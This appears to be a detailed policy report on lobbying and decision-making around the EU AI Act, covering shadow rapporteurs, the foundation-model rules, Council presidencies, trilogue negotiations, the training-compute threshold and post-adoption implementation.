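Shadow rapporteurs matter because most of their group usually votes the way they recommend. Political scientists measure a group's cohesion with an agreement index. It takes the largest of the group's yes, no and abstention totals, subtracts half of the other two combined, and divides the result by the number of members who took part. A unanimous group scores 100%, and one that splits equally among the three options scores zero.

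VoteWatch Europe, which tracked MEPs' votes, put the groups' cohesion scores for 2009 to 2014 at roughly 95% for the Greens, 93% for the EPP, 92% for the social democrats and 88% for the liberals. The far left scored about 79%, and the most Eurosceptic group 49%. A score of 93% means that about 95% of the members who took part voted the same way. The EPP had about 177 MEPs in 2023, so an advocate who convinced its shadow rapporteur could expect nearly 170 votes.

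Unlike Labour MPs, MEPs have no government to protect, but they still mostly follow their group. They do so because they vote on far more subjects than they can study and rely on the colleague who has followed the bill. Häge and Ringe (2020) note that shadow rapporteurs influence colleagues' votes by how they present a bill's contents and consequences.

MEPs also answer to a national party, which usually decides who gets a winnable place on its list at the next election. In *Parliamentary Behavior with Two Principals* (2002), Simon Hix found that national parties' positions predicted MEPs' votes better than those of the European groups. MEPs who side with their national party don't seem to publicise it. *Exploring the Political Agenda of the European Parliament* (2016) found that MEPs who tended to side with their national party in the 2009 to 2014 term had 14% lower odds of speaking on a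 given topic. An advocate who has convinced a group's shadow rapporteur can therefore still lose the votes of its members from one country, perhaps without hearing why.

### How much influence a rapporteur has

Research suggests that rapporteurs have less power than lobbyists tend to assume. In *The policy impact of leadership in committees*, Costello and Thomson (2010) tested what determines the opinions that Parliament adopts. The most important factor, ahead of any characteristic of the rapporteur, was the position of the median MEP, the one in the middle when all members are ranked by how much regulation they want.

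The study did find that rapporteurs had influence when Parliament and the Council aimed for an early agreement, and under the consultation procedure, in which Parliament only gives advice. Early agreements have since become the normal way to pass EU laws, and the AI Act was one, so rapporteurs may well have more influence now than the study's average suggests. Rapporteurs with influence used it mainly to advance national interests rather than those of their political group, so advocates should look at a rapporteur's country as well as the party. Costello and Thomson found in *The nexus of bicameralism* that the choice of rapporteur also affects how much Parliament wins from the Council.

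The median MEP probably constrains negotiators most on subjects that members already care about, such as facial recognition, which the political groups had argued about for years. Few MEPs probably had a settled view on how a developer should test a language model, so the negotiators had more freedom to write those rules.

A shadow rapporteur from a small group can also be worth an advocate's time. *Rapporteur-shadow rapporteur networks in the European Parliament* tests the idea that members of small parties deal with more colleagues on more subjects because they have fewer people to share the work. Those contacts could partly make up for their party's small number of votes.

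### Foundation models before and after ChatGPT

Advocates were asking for rules on general-purpose AI well before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) proposed complete articles for the Act in May of that year, when MEPs were writing their amendments. It argued that a flaw in one model could spread to hundreds of products, and that small European companies would otherwise bear the legal burden for systems built mainly by American companies. The paper never mentioned superintelligence or extinction, and a pro-business MEP could comfortably repeat its argument.

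It is hard to say who influenced whom, because the Slovenian presidency of the Council had already drafted an article on general-purpose systems, and Axel Voss, a German member of the EPP, had suggested a version of one of the institute's requests in a draft opinion for the legal affairs committee.

The requests had made little progress by February 2023, when Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) that Parliament and the Council had both postponed the question. In March, Benifei and Tudorache proposed classifying systems that produce complex text without human oversight as high-risk, which would have brought ChatGPT under the Act's strictest rules for permitted systems. Voss objected that this would cover many activities "that are not risky at all".

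The negotiators then turned to a narrower category, foundation models, which are trained on broad data and which others can adapt to many tasks. A leaked draft of 14 April, the *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* (2023), contained a new Article 28b on these models. Before release, developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, with independent experts involved. They would also have to test their models extensively, document them and register them in an EU database. The draft cites amendment numbers beside several other clauses but not beside Article 28b, so the negotiators probably wrote most of it themselves, long after the deadline for amendments.

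Within days, twelve MEPs published *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). They were both rapporteurs, eight shadow rapporteurs from five of the seven political groups, and two MEPs responsible for other committees' opinions. They promised rules "specifically tailored to foundation models" and asked the presidents of the United States and the European Commission to convene a world summit on AI. Britain hosted one that November.

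The twelve MEPs were partly responding to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. They shared some of the letter's concerns but not its "more alarmist statements". They had already rejected the pause, according to Table.Media's *Parliament to add general-purpose AI to AI Act* (2023). But all of them, including members of the EPP and of the conservative group to its right, were willing to cite the letter in public.

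Euractiv's *MEPs close in on rules for general purpose AI, foundation models* (2023) reported that MEPs had planned to confirm their deal on the bill on 19 April but spent the meeting on technical details of the foundation-model rules. They reached a deal about a week later. The two committees approved the text on 11 May by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. The plenary followed on 14 June by 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. Inside Privacy (2023) described the foundation-model rules as perhaps Parliament's most significant change to the bill.

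### Which requests reached the text

OpenAI also sent European officials a seven-page white paper in September 2022, four months after the Future of Life Institute published its articles. Perrigo (2023) published the paper in TIME with *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, was not by itself a high-risk system, and worried that the Act might treat all its general-purpose systems as high-risk by default.

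| Asked by | Request | Parliament's position in June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Cover general-purpose systems by default, whatever their use | Partly: separate duties for foundation models |
| Future of Life Institute | Apply the other high-risk requirements as far as possible | No: a shorter list of duties |
| Future of Life Institute | Make developers assess foreseeable misuse | Largely: they must assess and reduce foreseeable risks |
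| Future of Life Institute | Register systems and give instructions to the companies using them | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute | Require an outside assessment before release | No |
| OpenAI | Do not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | Yes |
| OpenAI | Drop an amendment making realistic AI text and images high-risk | Yes |
| OpenAI | Exempt minor uses in hiring and education | Largely |
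| Microsoft | Regulate applications, not the underlying technology | No |

The outside assessment was the institute's most demanding request. A notified body, an organisation that a government authorises to check products, would have examined a developer's documents and quality controls before release. The April draft was weaker, requiring developers to involve independent experts, and the adopted text mentioned such experts only as one example of a suitable method. Parliament therefore voted for a duty to test models before release but left developers to judge their own results. The institute's *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) still called for third-party assessment in July.

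The best evidence that AI safety advocates influenced the text is its vocabulary. Article 28b required appropriate levels of "corrigibility", a term from AI safety research for how readily a system lets people correct it or shut it down. The April draft also defined "large training runs" and required a new AI Office to track them. Both ideas remained in the adopted text. Neither appears in the Future of Life Institute's 2022 articles, and a legislator regulating hiring software would be unlikely to think of them. Somebody familiar with AI safety probably suggested them, but the drafts contain no record of who did.

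The draft's "know your business customer" checks also disappeared. They would have required developers to collect a copy of an identity document from each company that built on their model. This might have helped catch misuse, but it would have been very hard to apply to a model anyone can download.

The Future Society's influence is even harder to trace. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) quotes a report in which The Future Society warned about the "technical opacity" of advanced models and criticised developers for racing to build systems they themselves called dangerous. Those are reasons to regulate foundation models, but they are too general to match with particular clauses in Article 28b.

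### Advocates or ChatGPT?

The release of ChatGPT explains the timing of Parliament's shift on foundation models far better than advocacy does. Advocates had been making their case for about a year, but both Parliament and the Council had put the question off. Within five months of the release, both rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs from five political groups had promised rules on these models. In a joint letter, they cited public access to powerful AI and the previous year's rapid progress as reasons for reconsidering. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) also describes legislators as surprised by the popularity of such systems.

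Benifei and Tudorache had presented their high-risk proposal about a week before the pause letter appeared, so the letter could not have started the process. It may have helped keep the subject urgent while they negotiated.

Like the safety groups, researchers concerned mainly with AI's present harms argued that the Act had to cover general-purpose systems. The AI Now Institute published their brief in April, and more than 50 people and organisations backed it.

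ChatGPT explains less about the content of the rules. A chatbot that writes convincing text led MEPs to think about labelling and copyright, and they would probably have added duties on both without help from safety groups. They could have borrowed risk assessment and registration from the Act's existing rules for high-risk systems. They were much less likely to have come up with corrigibility or the monitoring of large training runs on their own. The advocates therefore probably contributed a few important phrases and spent a year explaining the subject to people who suddenly needed to understand it.

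### Did companies get what they wanted?

After reading OpenAI's white paper, Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for." The table mostly supports her claim, but it doesn't show that the paper caused the result. OpenAI sent the paper to the Commission and the Council, not to Parliament. Six months later, Benifei and Tudorache still proposed to make systems like ChatGPT high-risk, and they changed their approach only after that.

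Corporate Europe Observatory attributes the change to lobbying. It counted 277 meetings on AI that MEPs had registered in 2023 by mid-October. Of these, 185 were with companies and trade associations, and about one in ten were with civil society. March was the busiest month, with 67 meetings. The American Chamber of Commerce had seven that month, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green shadow rapporteur, said OpenAI showed her what ChatGPT could do and asked for "flexibility", while Microsoft's ethics team preferred voluntary commitments.

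The real numbers are probably higher, since only MEPs in certain key positions had to publish their meetings. But lobbyists would have lobbied Parliament heavily in March whether or not they had any effect, because the rapporteurs made their proposal that month. The EPP opposed the proposal, and Benifei and Tudorache's own groups had only about 245 of the 705 seats. Parts of the high-risk approach also had problems unrelated to company profits. Fortune (2023) reported that critics of a similar plan in the Council thought its definition of general-purpose AI was too vague and its legal duties were too heavy for open-source projects.

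Companies also lost the argument that mattered most to them, which was that the law should regulate how people use AI and not the technology itself. Microsoft made this case to the Commission in March 2023, and OpenAI had made it before ChatGPT came out, but Parliament regulated the models. An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that the company supported making foundation models a separate category. It may have done so because the alternative was worse. National governments then bargained over Parliament's text in the trilogue.

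### Lobbyists' text in amendments

Copying is easiest to see in an earlier law, the EU's data protection regulation. In 2013 a German website called LobbyPlag compared amendments to the regulation with documents from lobbyists. According to The Daily Dot, it found 64 cases of identical text, with eBay, Amazon and the American Chamber of Commerce among the sources. Open Rights Group's *Data Protection Regulation* briefing reports that lobbyists' text appeared in 25% of Malcolm Harbour's amendments, 24% of Sajjad Karim's and 23% of Giles Chichester's. All three were British Conservatives.

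Their rivals said that MEPs on the privacy side copied too, The Independent reported. Eva Lichtenberger, a Green MEP, replied that industry had sent "hundreds and hundreds" of submissions and campaign groups far fewer. Copying a clause is not improper in itself, and safety groups write article text hoping someone will copy it, but the practice favours whoever can afford the most lawyers.

LobbyPlag could find only text that MEPs had copied closely. Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, looked for similar meaning instead. They compared 48,970 position papers from 2,558 associations and campaign groups with 51,432 speeches by MEPs and 104,996 amendments to 347 laws, all from the 2014 to 2019 term. Language models summarised the papers and rewrote the amendments as sentences a lobbyist might have written to support them.

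Suresh and colleagues had no list of confirmed cases of influence to check their results against, so they used retweets between MEPs and lobby groups as a stand-in for agreement. Given one pair of an MEP and a lobby group with a retweet and one without, their best method scored the pair with the retweet higher about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough to find patterns across groups, such as the centre-left's links with social causes. The researchers warn that similar views don't prove influence, since a lobby group may just agree with an MEP.

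Both methods also start from amendments that individual MEPs tabled, so they would probably miss most of Article 28b, which the rapporteurs and shadows drafted in closed meetings. The lobbying that mattered most on foundation models may not appear in the amendments.

### Watching the law after adoption

When Tudorache left Parliament at the 2024 election, advocates lost one of their two most useful contacts. Benifei stayed, and he and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, now co-chair a working group on how the Commission applies the AI Act. The group can question and embarrass officials, but it has no vote on most of their decisions.

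In March 2025 Benifei and other MEPs who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, about the draft code of practice for general-purpose models. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reported their "grave concern" that the draft reversed what legislators had intended. When the final code appeared in July, Benifei and McNamara accepted it as a "compromise that retains core protections", according to MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act's code of practice* (2025). The letter may have helped save some of those protections, but many others were also pressing the Commission.

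That September, Benifei and Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green who had been a shadow rapporteur on the Act, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. Governments had not reached an agreement by early December. Like British pledges, the signatures had no procedural effect, though both signatories had experience getting provisions into law.

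When MEPs revised the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, McNamara shared the work with Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the EPP. Their draft contained only what the two could agree on, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs present first amendments to text on revision of AI Act*, and several shadow rapporteurs then published their own amendments. MLex's *EU lawmakers' political priorities take shape in AI Act amendments* described a clear divide between right and left. Parliament still adopted its position by 569 votes to 45.

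The EPP can now also win votes without the left, because it and the groups to its right have held a majority of seats since 2024. The Brussels Times' *US tech giants allying with European far-right to strip back EU rules* reports that far-right MEPs have already helped it do so. The digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying has grown from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million. Safety advocates will usually find the Green shadow rapporteur easier to persuade, but they may need the EPP shadow rapporteur's support more on the next AI bill.

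## Council presidencies, national governments and the trilogue

National governments adopted their version of the AI Act in December 2022, six months before MEPs adopted theirs. Neither version could become law without the other side's consent, so advocates who had won something in Parliament had to defend it against the Council. That is harder, because governments do most of their bargaining in private and the official in charge changes twice a year.

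### How governments agree on a position

A bill starts in a working party of specialists from the 27 national missions in Brussels. For the AI Act, this was the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society. Its members, known as attachés, go through the text article by article, and the chair redrafts it in response to their comments. In September 2022, the Czech chair circulated a third draft and invited governments to "indicate their strongest points" (Council of the EU, 2022). Such requests help a chair learn which objections a government will fight for and which it has only made for the record.

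The governments' ambassadors to the EU meet in a committee called Coreper, which takes up whatever the attachés can't settle. The text then goes to ministers, who often just approve what the ambassadors have agreed. The ministers' position, called the "general approach", becomes the Council's starting point for negotiating with Parliament.

The government that holds the Council presidency chairs most of these meetings for six months. Its officials decide how often the working party discusses a bill, write the compromise drafts, and choose when to ask for a decision. They also negotiate with Parliament on behalf of all 27 governments. By convention, the presidency acts as an honest broker and doesn't use the role to promote its own country's interests. But writing the drafts still gives it an advantage, because everyone else has to ask for changes.

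A sympathetic presidency helps advocates, but only for a short time. Seven governments held the presidency between the Commission's proposal for the AI Act and the Council's final vote. The order is fixed years ahead, so advocates can start meeting a government's officials well before its presidency begins, while those officials are still choosing priorities.

Advocates often have to meet officials in the national capital, because an attaché who likes their wording still follows instructions from home, where several ministries may disagree. In Germany in 2023, the economy ministry, run by a Green, and the digital ministry, run by a liberal, both had a say on the AI Act. Few safety groups can afford to follow such arguments in 27 countries, whereas large technology companies have staff in many of them.

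Advocates who persuade a single government can still get an idea discussed, even if that government does not hold the presidency. During the 2026 revision of the AI Act, Spain proposed banning an additional practice. Belgium supported the aim in written comments published by the Council of the EU, but had reservations about the proposal.

### General-purpose AI from Slovenia to Spain

Slovenia, which held the presidency in the second half of 2021, concluded that the Act should exclude general-purpose systems because they had no specific intended purpose. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the November draft, whose new Article 52a would have applied the Act only when someone used a general-purpose system in a high-risk application. A company that built a hiring tool on a language model would have had duties, but the model's developer would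 not.

France took over the presidency in January 2022 and drew the opposite conclusion from the same problem. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) reports that in May the French deleted Slovenia's article and added three of their own. France argued in its draft that general-purpose AI systems were so unusual that their developers needed "proportionate and tailored requirements" (Council of the EU, 2022). The developers would also have to help companies that built products on their systems comply with the law.

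The Czech presidency kept general-purpose AI in the law but left the Commission to settle the details of developers' duties later through implementing acts. A developer could avoid these duties by ruling out high-risk uses in good faith. Ministers adopted this general approach unanimously on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Deferring the details probably made it easier for them to agree.

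Sweden then waited for Parliament to finish its position. The first trilogue took place on 14 June 2023, the day of Parliament's vote, and Spain took over as chair two weeks later. By then Parliament wanted the law itself to set detailed duties for foundation models. The Council's text was more than six months old, and the field had changed a great deal since it was written.

### Inside a trilogue

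The main sessions are called political trilogues. The rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs attend for Parliament, a minister or senior official from the presidency speaks for the Council, and the Commission sends a commissioner or senior staff. In the last AI Act trilogue, Carme Artigas, Spain's state secretary for digital affairs, led the Council's side, and Thierry Breton represented the Commission.

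Trilogue negotiators work from a four-column table. The first three columns contain the Commission's proposal, Parliament's position and the Council's position. The fourth is for the compromise, which officials draft row by row in technical meetings between the political sessions. They mark agreed rows in green and leave the hardest ones for the politicians. Agreement on any row is provisional, because either side can reopen it if the rest of the deal goes badly.

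The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note the Spanish presidency sent to ambassadors on 17 October, shows how slow the negotiations were. Negotiators settled some of the easier parts at the second political trilogue in July, but at the third, in early October, they failed to settle which systems counted as high-risk. Officials held four technical meetings over the next two weeks to prepare for the fourth trilogue on 24 October.

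The presidency also has to negotiate with the other governments, because it can depart from the Council's position only if they let it. Before each session it asks their ambassadors for "flexibility", meaning permission to give way. In a second Council of the EU note (2023), dated 28 November, Spain listed six places where Parliament wanted delegated acts and governments wanted implementing acts, which give governments more control. Spain said it would insist on implementing acts, then asked which of the six it could concede.

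Twelve topics were left for the fifth and final trilogue, which opened on the afternoon of 6 December. The negotiators talked for about 22 hours, stopped to sleep, resumed on the morning of 8 December, and reached a deal shortly before midnight. They had largely settled the rules on general-purpose AI during the first night, and spent much of the remaining time on facial recognition and policing.

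Exhausted negotiators make concessions in such sessions, but advocates have little chance of influencing them by then. The negotiators choose between drafts that officials prepared days or weeks earlier, and have no time to consider a new one. An advocate who wants a particular sentence in the law needs to get it into the fourth column during the technical meetings.

The 2026 revision of the AI Act followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. On 17 April, Cyprus, then holding the presidency, asked governments for flexibility on five topics, according to Council of the EU (2026). Negotiators had already agreed that the new ban should cover sexual deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse material. The last scheduled trilogue still ended without a deal, so negotiators had to arrange more talks for May. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler,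 streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported.

### Where the training-compute threshold came from

Parliament had wanted duties for every foundation model. By October 2023 the negotiators were moving towards tiers, with light duties for most models and heavier ones for the most capable. The Future Society had published a plan for tiers in September. It was hard to decide which models belonged in the top tier, because nobody had a reliable test of how capable or dangerous a model was.

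The Spanish note of 17 October suggested using the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in. Developers know this number before a model is finished, and models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable. The note proposed setting the threshold at the level expected of the best models of 2024 and 2025. It acknowledged that the method was based on recent research into language models only, and that more efficient training would make any fixed number outdated.

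Engineers estimate the number of operations needed to train a model by multiplying its parameters (adjustable numbers) by its training tokens (words or pieces of words), then by about six. Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, which gives about 8.4 × 10^23 operations.

On 30 October, President Biden ordered American developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Spain's draft of 28 November set the same threshold. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the Spanish draft would probably not have covered any model then on the market.

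The 6 December draft, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), lowered the threshold to 10^25, which GPT-4 exceeded and Llama 2 did not. The new threshold probably came from the Commission, because the draft marks its changes against an earlier "Commission compromise proposal". The Commission is officially a mediator in a trilogue, but it can have a lot of influence over a compromise when it writes the text.

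### France, Germany and Italy object

A deal on tiers seemed close after the fourth trilogue on 24 October, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). Spain circulated a draft on 5 November. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) describes how, two days later, Spain proposed that the Commission alone should enforce the duties on foundation models, with power to demand access to the models.

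That week, French, German and Italian officials told the working party that they opposed any binding rules on foundation models. Parliament's staff walked out of a technical meeting the next day because they had nothing left to negotiate. The three governments then set out their alternative in a joint paper. They mainly argued that the risks come from how people apply AI, so the law should regulate its uses rather than the underlying technology, according to a TechInformed article citing Reuters.

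France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish a model card describing the model, its intended uses and the results of tests for bias, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. A European body would draw up guidelines. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that there would be no penalties at first, but that governments could add some later if companies broke the code.

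The argument about applications is reasonable for many of the harms the AI Act was written to prevent. A model discriminates against job applicants when an employer uses it for hiring, and the employer can test for that. But the argument works badly for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. That person would use the model directly, without an employer or hospital in between to test it, so only the developer can test for the danger before release.

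Two start-ups strongly influenced the objections. Mistral, a Paris company founded in April 2023, argued that Europe should regulate products rather than the underlying models. Cédric O, an adviser to Mistral and an early shareholder, had been France's digital minister when the French presidency added general-purpose AI to the law in May 2022. In Germany, Aleph Alpha had just announced a funding round of about $500 million, and the economy minister, Robert Habeck, had joined the company to celebrate it. Italy had no developer of similar prominence, so lobbying by a national champion explains its position less well.

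The tiers were unlikely to hurt these companies much at first. Taylor Wessing noted that the strictest duties would fall mainly on non-European developers. Mistral may have worried more about the models it hoped to build next, or about customers and investors seeing Europe as a difficult place to build them. The governments had also long wanted at least one European company to compete with the Americans, which gave them another reason to object.

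Scientists and safety groups directed much of their response at the German government. On 28 November, AI experts warned it in a letter that dropping foundation models would be "a historic failure". The Future of Life Institute had argued earlier that regulating the models would protect small European companies, an argument well suited to governments that said they were defending European business. DigitalEurope, a trade association, and more than 30 other industry groups asked instead for fewer rules on these models.

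The lobbying did not persuade the three governments before the next meeting. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported that they still did not support Spain's approach as ambassadors prepared to discuss it on 1 December. But MEPs refused to accept a law without binding duties on the models, so the three governments had to consider whether they were willing to lose the whole Act.

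### Could three governments have blocked the law?

The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) gives the population figures for votes in 2026, which are close to those of 2023. Germany has 18.47% of the EU's people, France 15.18% and Italy 13.19%, or 46.84% together. If all three oppose a law, the other 24 governments represent only 53.16%, below the 65% they need.

Even so, the law would pass, because a blocking minority needs a fourth government. Germany, France and Italy could block it if Malta, with 0.13% of the EU's population, joined them.

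Advocates who could win over only one of the three should choose Germany, if population were all that mattered:

- Without Germany, France and Italy have 28.37%. They need at least two partners with more than 6.63% between them, such as Romania and Belgium, which would bring them to 35.21%.
- Without France, Germany and Italy have 31.66%. The Netherlands and Malta would bring them to 35.81%.
- Without Italy, Germany and France have 33.65%. Denmark and Malta would bring them to 35.10%.

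The 13 smallest countries could also block a law together, although they have less than 10% of the EU's population.

The Council rarely forces a vote against three of its largest members, so France, Germany and Italy had a lot of power even without a fourth partner. Deadlines also strengthened their position. Spain wanted a deal before its presidency ended on 31 December, and Belgium, which held the next presidency, would have only a few months to finish the law before the European elections of June 2024.

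### What the December deal kept

The drafts from October to December show how much the duties changed in seven weeks.

| | Options, 17 October | Spain's draft, 28 November | Draft of 6 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the top tier | Training computation expected of the best models of 2024–25 | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Who must evaluate their models | Developers of all foundation models | Developers of all general-purpose models | Developers of models with systemic risk |
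| Adversarial testing, or deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave | Outside testers approved by the AI Office | No requirement | Developers must do it, but need no outsiders |
| Outside checks | Regular checks by independent auditors | No regular audits | No regular audits |
| Source of the risks to assess | Not specified | Release and use | Development, release and use |

Spain described its November draft as containing "only very limited obligations". The December draft restored some of the missing obligations. Developers of the most capable models would have to evaluate them, try to make them misbehave, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The draft also added "development" to the sources of risk, which mattered to safety advocates because a model can be dangerous while its developer is still testing it.

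The December text also listed the risks that worried these advocates most, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". According to the draft, "international approaches" had identified these risks. Britain had hosted a summit on AI safety in early November, so diplomats may have influenced the wording as much as lobbyists in Brussels did.

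Advocates did not get outside testing back. In October the negotiators had been considering a plan for testers approved by the AI Office to examine a model before release and send the office their results. This was the closest the AI Act came to an independent pre-release safety test, and it disappeared within six weeks. The October paper had only listed it as an option, so it might not have survived anyway, but the objections from France, Germany and Italy probably hurt its chances.

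The code of conduct that the three governments wanted became the voluntary code of practice. Developers who ignored it would have to prove compliance another way, and the final Act added fines. The governments also won exemptions for open-source models, Mistral's speciality at the time, unless a model carried systemic risk.

France kept complaining after the deal, and President Macron criticised it within days. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* notes that uncertainty lasted until ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024. All 27 governments supported it in the end. Three weeks later, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed some of the MEPs who had heard for months that Mistral was Europe's independent alternative to American companies.

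### Who can see the text

Presidency notes for a trilogue are usually marked "LIMITE", which restricts them to EU institutions and national governments. In December 2023, Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) published a version of the trilogue's four-column table for outsiders. The first three columns were copied from public documents, but an AI system generated the compromises in the fourth.

In April 2015 Emilio De Capitani, a former European Parliament official, challenged this secrecy by asking Parliament for the tables from several ongoing negotiations. Parliament eventually identified seven and released five in full. It withheld the fourth column of the other two, which concerned the EU police agency Europol, partly because disclosure would expose the rapporteur and shadow rapporteurs to public pressure.

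He won. The EU General Court held in *Judgment of the General Court (Seventh Chamber, Extended Composition)* (2018) that the institutions cannot presume that the fourth column should stay secret. They have to show how releasing a particular document would seriously harm the negotiation. Parliament told the court that 70% to 80% of EU laws followed a trilogue, and that both institutions then usually adopted the agreed texts without substantial changes. Citizens who see only the final vote therefore miss the stage when negotiators decide most of the law.

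The ruling has been of limited use to lobbyists. Access Info explains that it doesn't require the institutions to publish the tables proactively, so somebody has to request each document. The institutions normally have 15 working days to answer. Anyone who requested Spain's note of 28 November 2023 on the day it appeared could have waited until 19 December for a reply, 11 days after the deal. Agence Europe reported that De Capitani later went back to court because he was dissatisfied with how the institutions had complied.

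Most groups get the text through leaks. Dozens of MEPs, assistants, attachés and ministry officials see each draft, and some pass it to journalists or to campaigners they trust. Open Future, a digital policy think tank, has published several AI Act drafts, including the one from 6 December. Leaks make trilogues less secret than the rules suggest, but they favour groups with good contacts, and a small organisation outside Brussels may see a draft too late to respond.

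Negotiators have a fair argument for some secrecy. If Parliament had seen Spain ask governments which of six points they could concede, it would have had little reason to give way on any of them. But this justifies hiding a side's negotiating instructions more than the compromise text, which both sides have already seen.

### How much influence a presidency has

The French lawyer Jean-Louis Dewost called the presidency "responsibility without power". A presidency inherits most of its agenda from its predecessors and the Commission, and six months is too short to take a typical bill from start to finish. Jonas Tallberg replied in *The agenda-shaping powers of the EU Council Presidency* (2003) that a chair can raise new subjects, give existing ones more or less attention, and keep unwelcome ones off the agenda.

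Robert Thomson tested the question in *The Council Presidency in the European Union* (2008), subtitled *Responsibility with Power* in reply to Dewost. He compared what governments had wanted on disputed points in EU laws with what the laws contained. The results tended to be closer to a government's position if it held the presidency when the Council adopted the law. *The Power of the Presidency in EU Council Decision-making* (2007), by Jelmer Schalk and colleagues, also found the advantage in the final stage. A government that chairs only the early discussions may therefore gain little.

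Frank Häge's *The scheduling power of the EU Council Presidency* (2017) used records of how long working parties met over two decades to measure the attention given to each policy area. It found that each area's share of meeting time changed considerably from one presidency to the next. This is good evidence that presidencies control the timetable. It doesn't show that they control results, because a working party can spend many hours on a bill without moving it towards what the chair wants.

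The AI Act gives some support to both sides. Slovenia and France wrote opposite rules on general-purpose AI within six months of each other, and neither text survived. Spain held the presidency at the end of the negotiations, when the research suggests a presidency has the most influence, yet it spent November looking for something that France, Germany and Italy would accept. Its greatest influence was probably on timing. If Spain had not been determined to finish in December, the three governments might have been able to delay the law until after the elections.

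### The presidencies of 2026 and 2027

Cyprus held the presidency in the first half of 2026 and completed the changes to the AI Act. Ireland took over in July and inherited the rest of the Digital Omnibus, which covers data protection, privacy and cyber incident reporting.

A new Council presidency can quickly reopen an argument, as it did with this part of the package. In June, governments removed a clause on training AI from the main text. By September, Ireland had restored it in a draft that the privacy group noyb obtained and published, according to The Brussels Times' *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (2026). The clause would let companies train AI on personal data without consent, on the basis of their own "legitimate interest". Campaigners told the newspaper that it went further than the Commission's proposal.

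More than 50 academics had already asked Ireland to step aside from digital and tax laws during its presidency, because so many large technology companies have their European headquarters there. Two companies, reportedly Apple and Microsoft, paid almost 40% of Ireland's corporate tax in 2024. The suspicion of Ireland is understandable, but Germany and other large countries also informally supported the idea. Governments agreed their position on the package on 21 October, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

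Ireland is also chairing the first main discussions of the Cloud and AI Development Act, which is meant to expand Europe's computing capacity. It planned only a progress report on the Act by December, and did not expect to finish revising the EU's Cybersecurity Act either. Tech Policy Press' *Ireland targets AI omnibus, child safety in EU presidency agenda* predicted that negotiations on the EU's next long-term budget would take up most of the government's time.

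Lithuania takes over on 1 January 2027 and will inherit whatever Ireland leaves unfinished, probably including all three of these files. Greece follows in July. Lithuania's programme puts defence and economic security first, according to Daily Baltic's *Lithuania prioritises defence and economic security for EU presidency* (2026). Safety advocates may therefore do better in Vilnius by talking about cyberattacks and dependence on foreign AI than about superintelligence.

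## Influence after the law is passed: AI Office consultations, implementing acts and British regulations

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" but doesn't list those risks. It also requires them to evaluate their models, without specifying who should run the tests or how thorough they should be. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been filling in these details since the Act became law in 2024. Advocates and companies that lost a point in the trilogue can try to win it back at this stage.

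### How the AI Act gets its details

| Instrument | Who drafts it | Who may comment | Who can block it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | Independent chairs appointed by the Commission | Participants approved by the AI Office | The Commission and the AI Board of national officials judge whether it is adequate; companies can refuse to sign | About nine months for the first one |
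| Guidelines | The Commission | Anyone, if it holds a consultation | Nobody, though a court can disagree with them | A few months |
| Delegated act | The Commission, after consulting national experts | Anyone, usually for four weeks | Parliament or the Council | At least three months after adoption, unless both agree sooner |
| Implementing act | The Commission | Anyone, usually for four weeks | A committee of national officials | About eight months for the 2026 enforcement rules |
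| Scientific panel alert | Independent experts on the panel | Nobody formally | Nobody, but the Commission decides whether to act on it | No set time |
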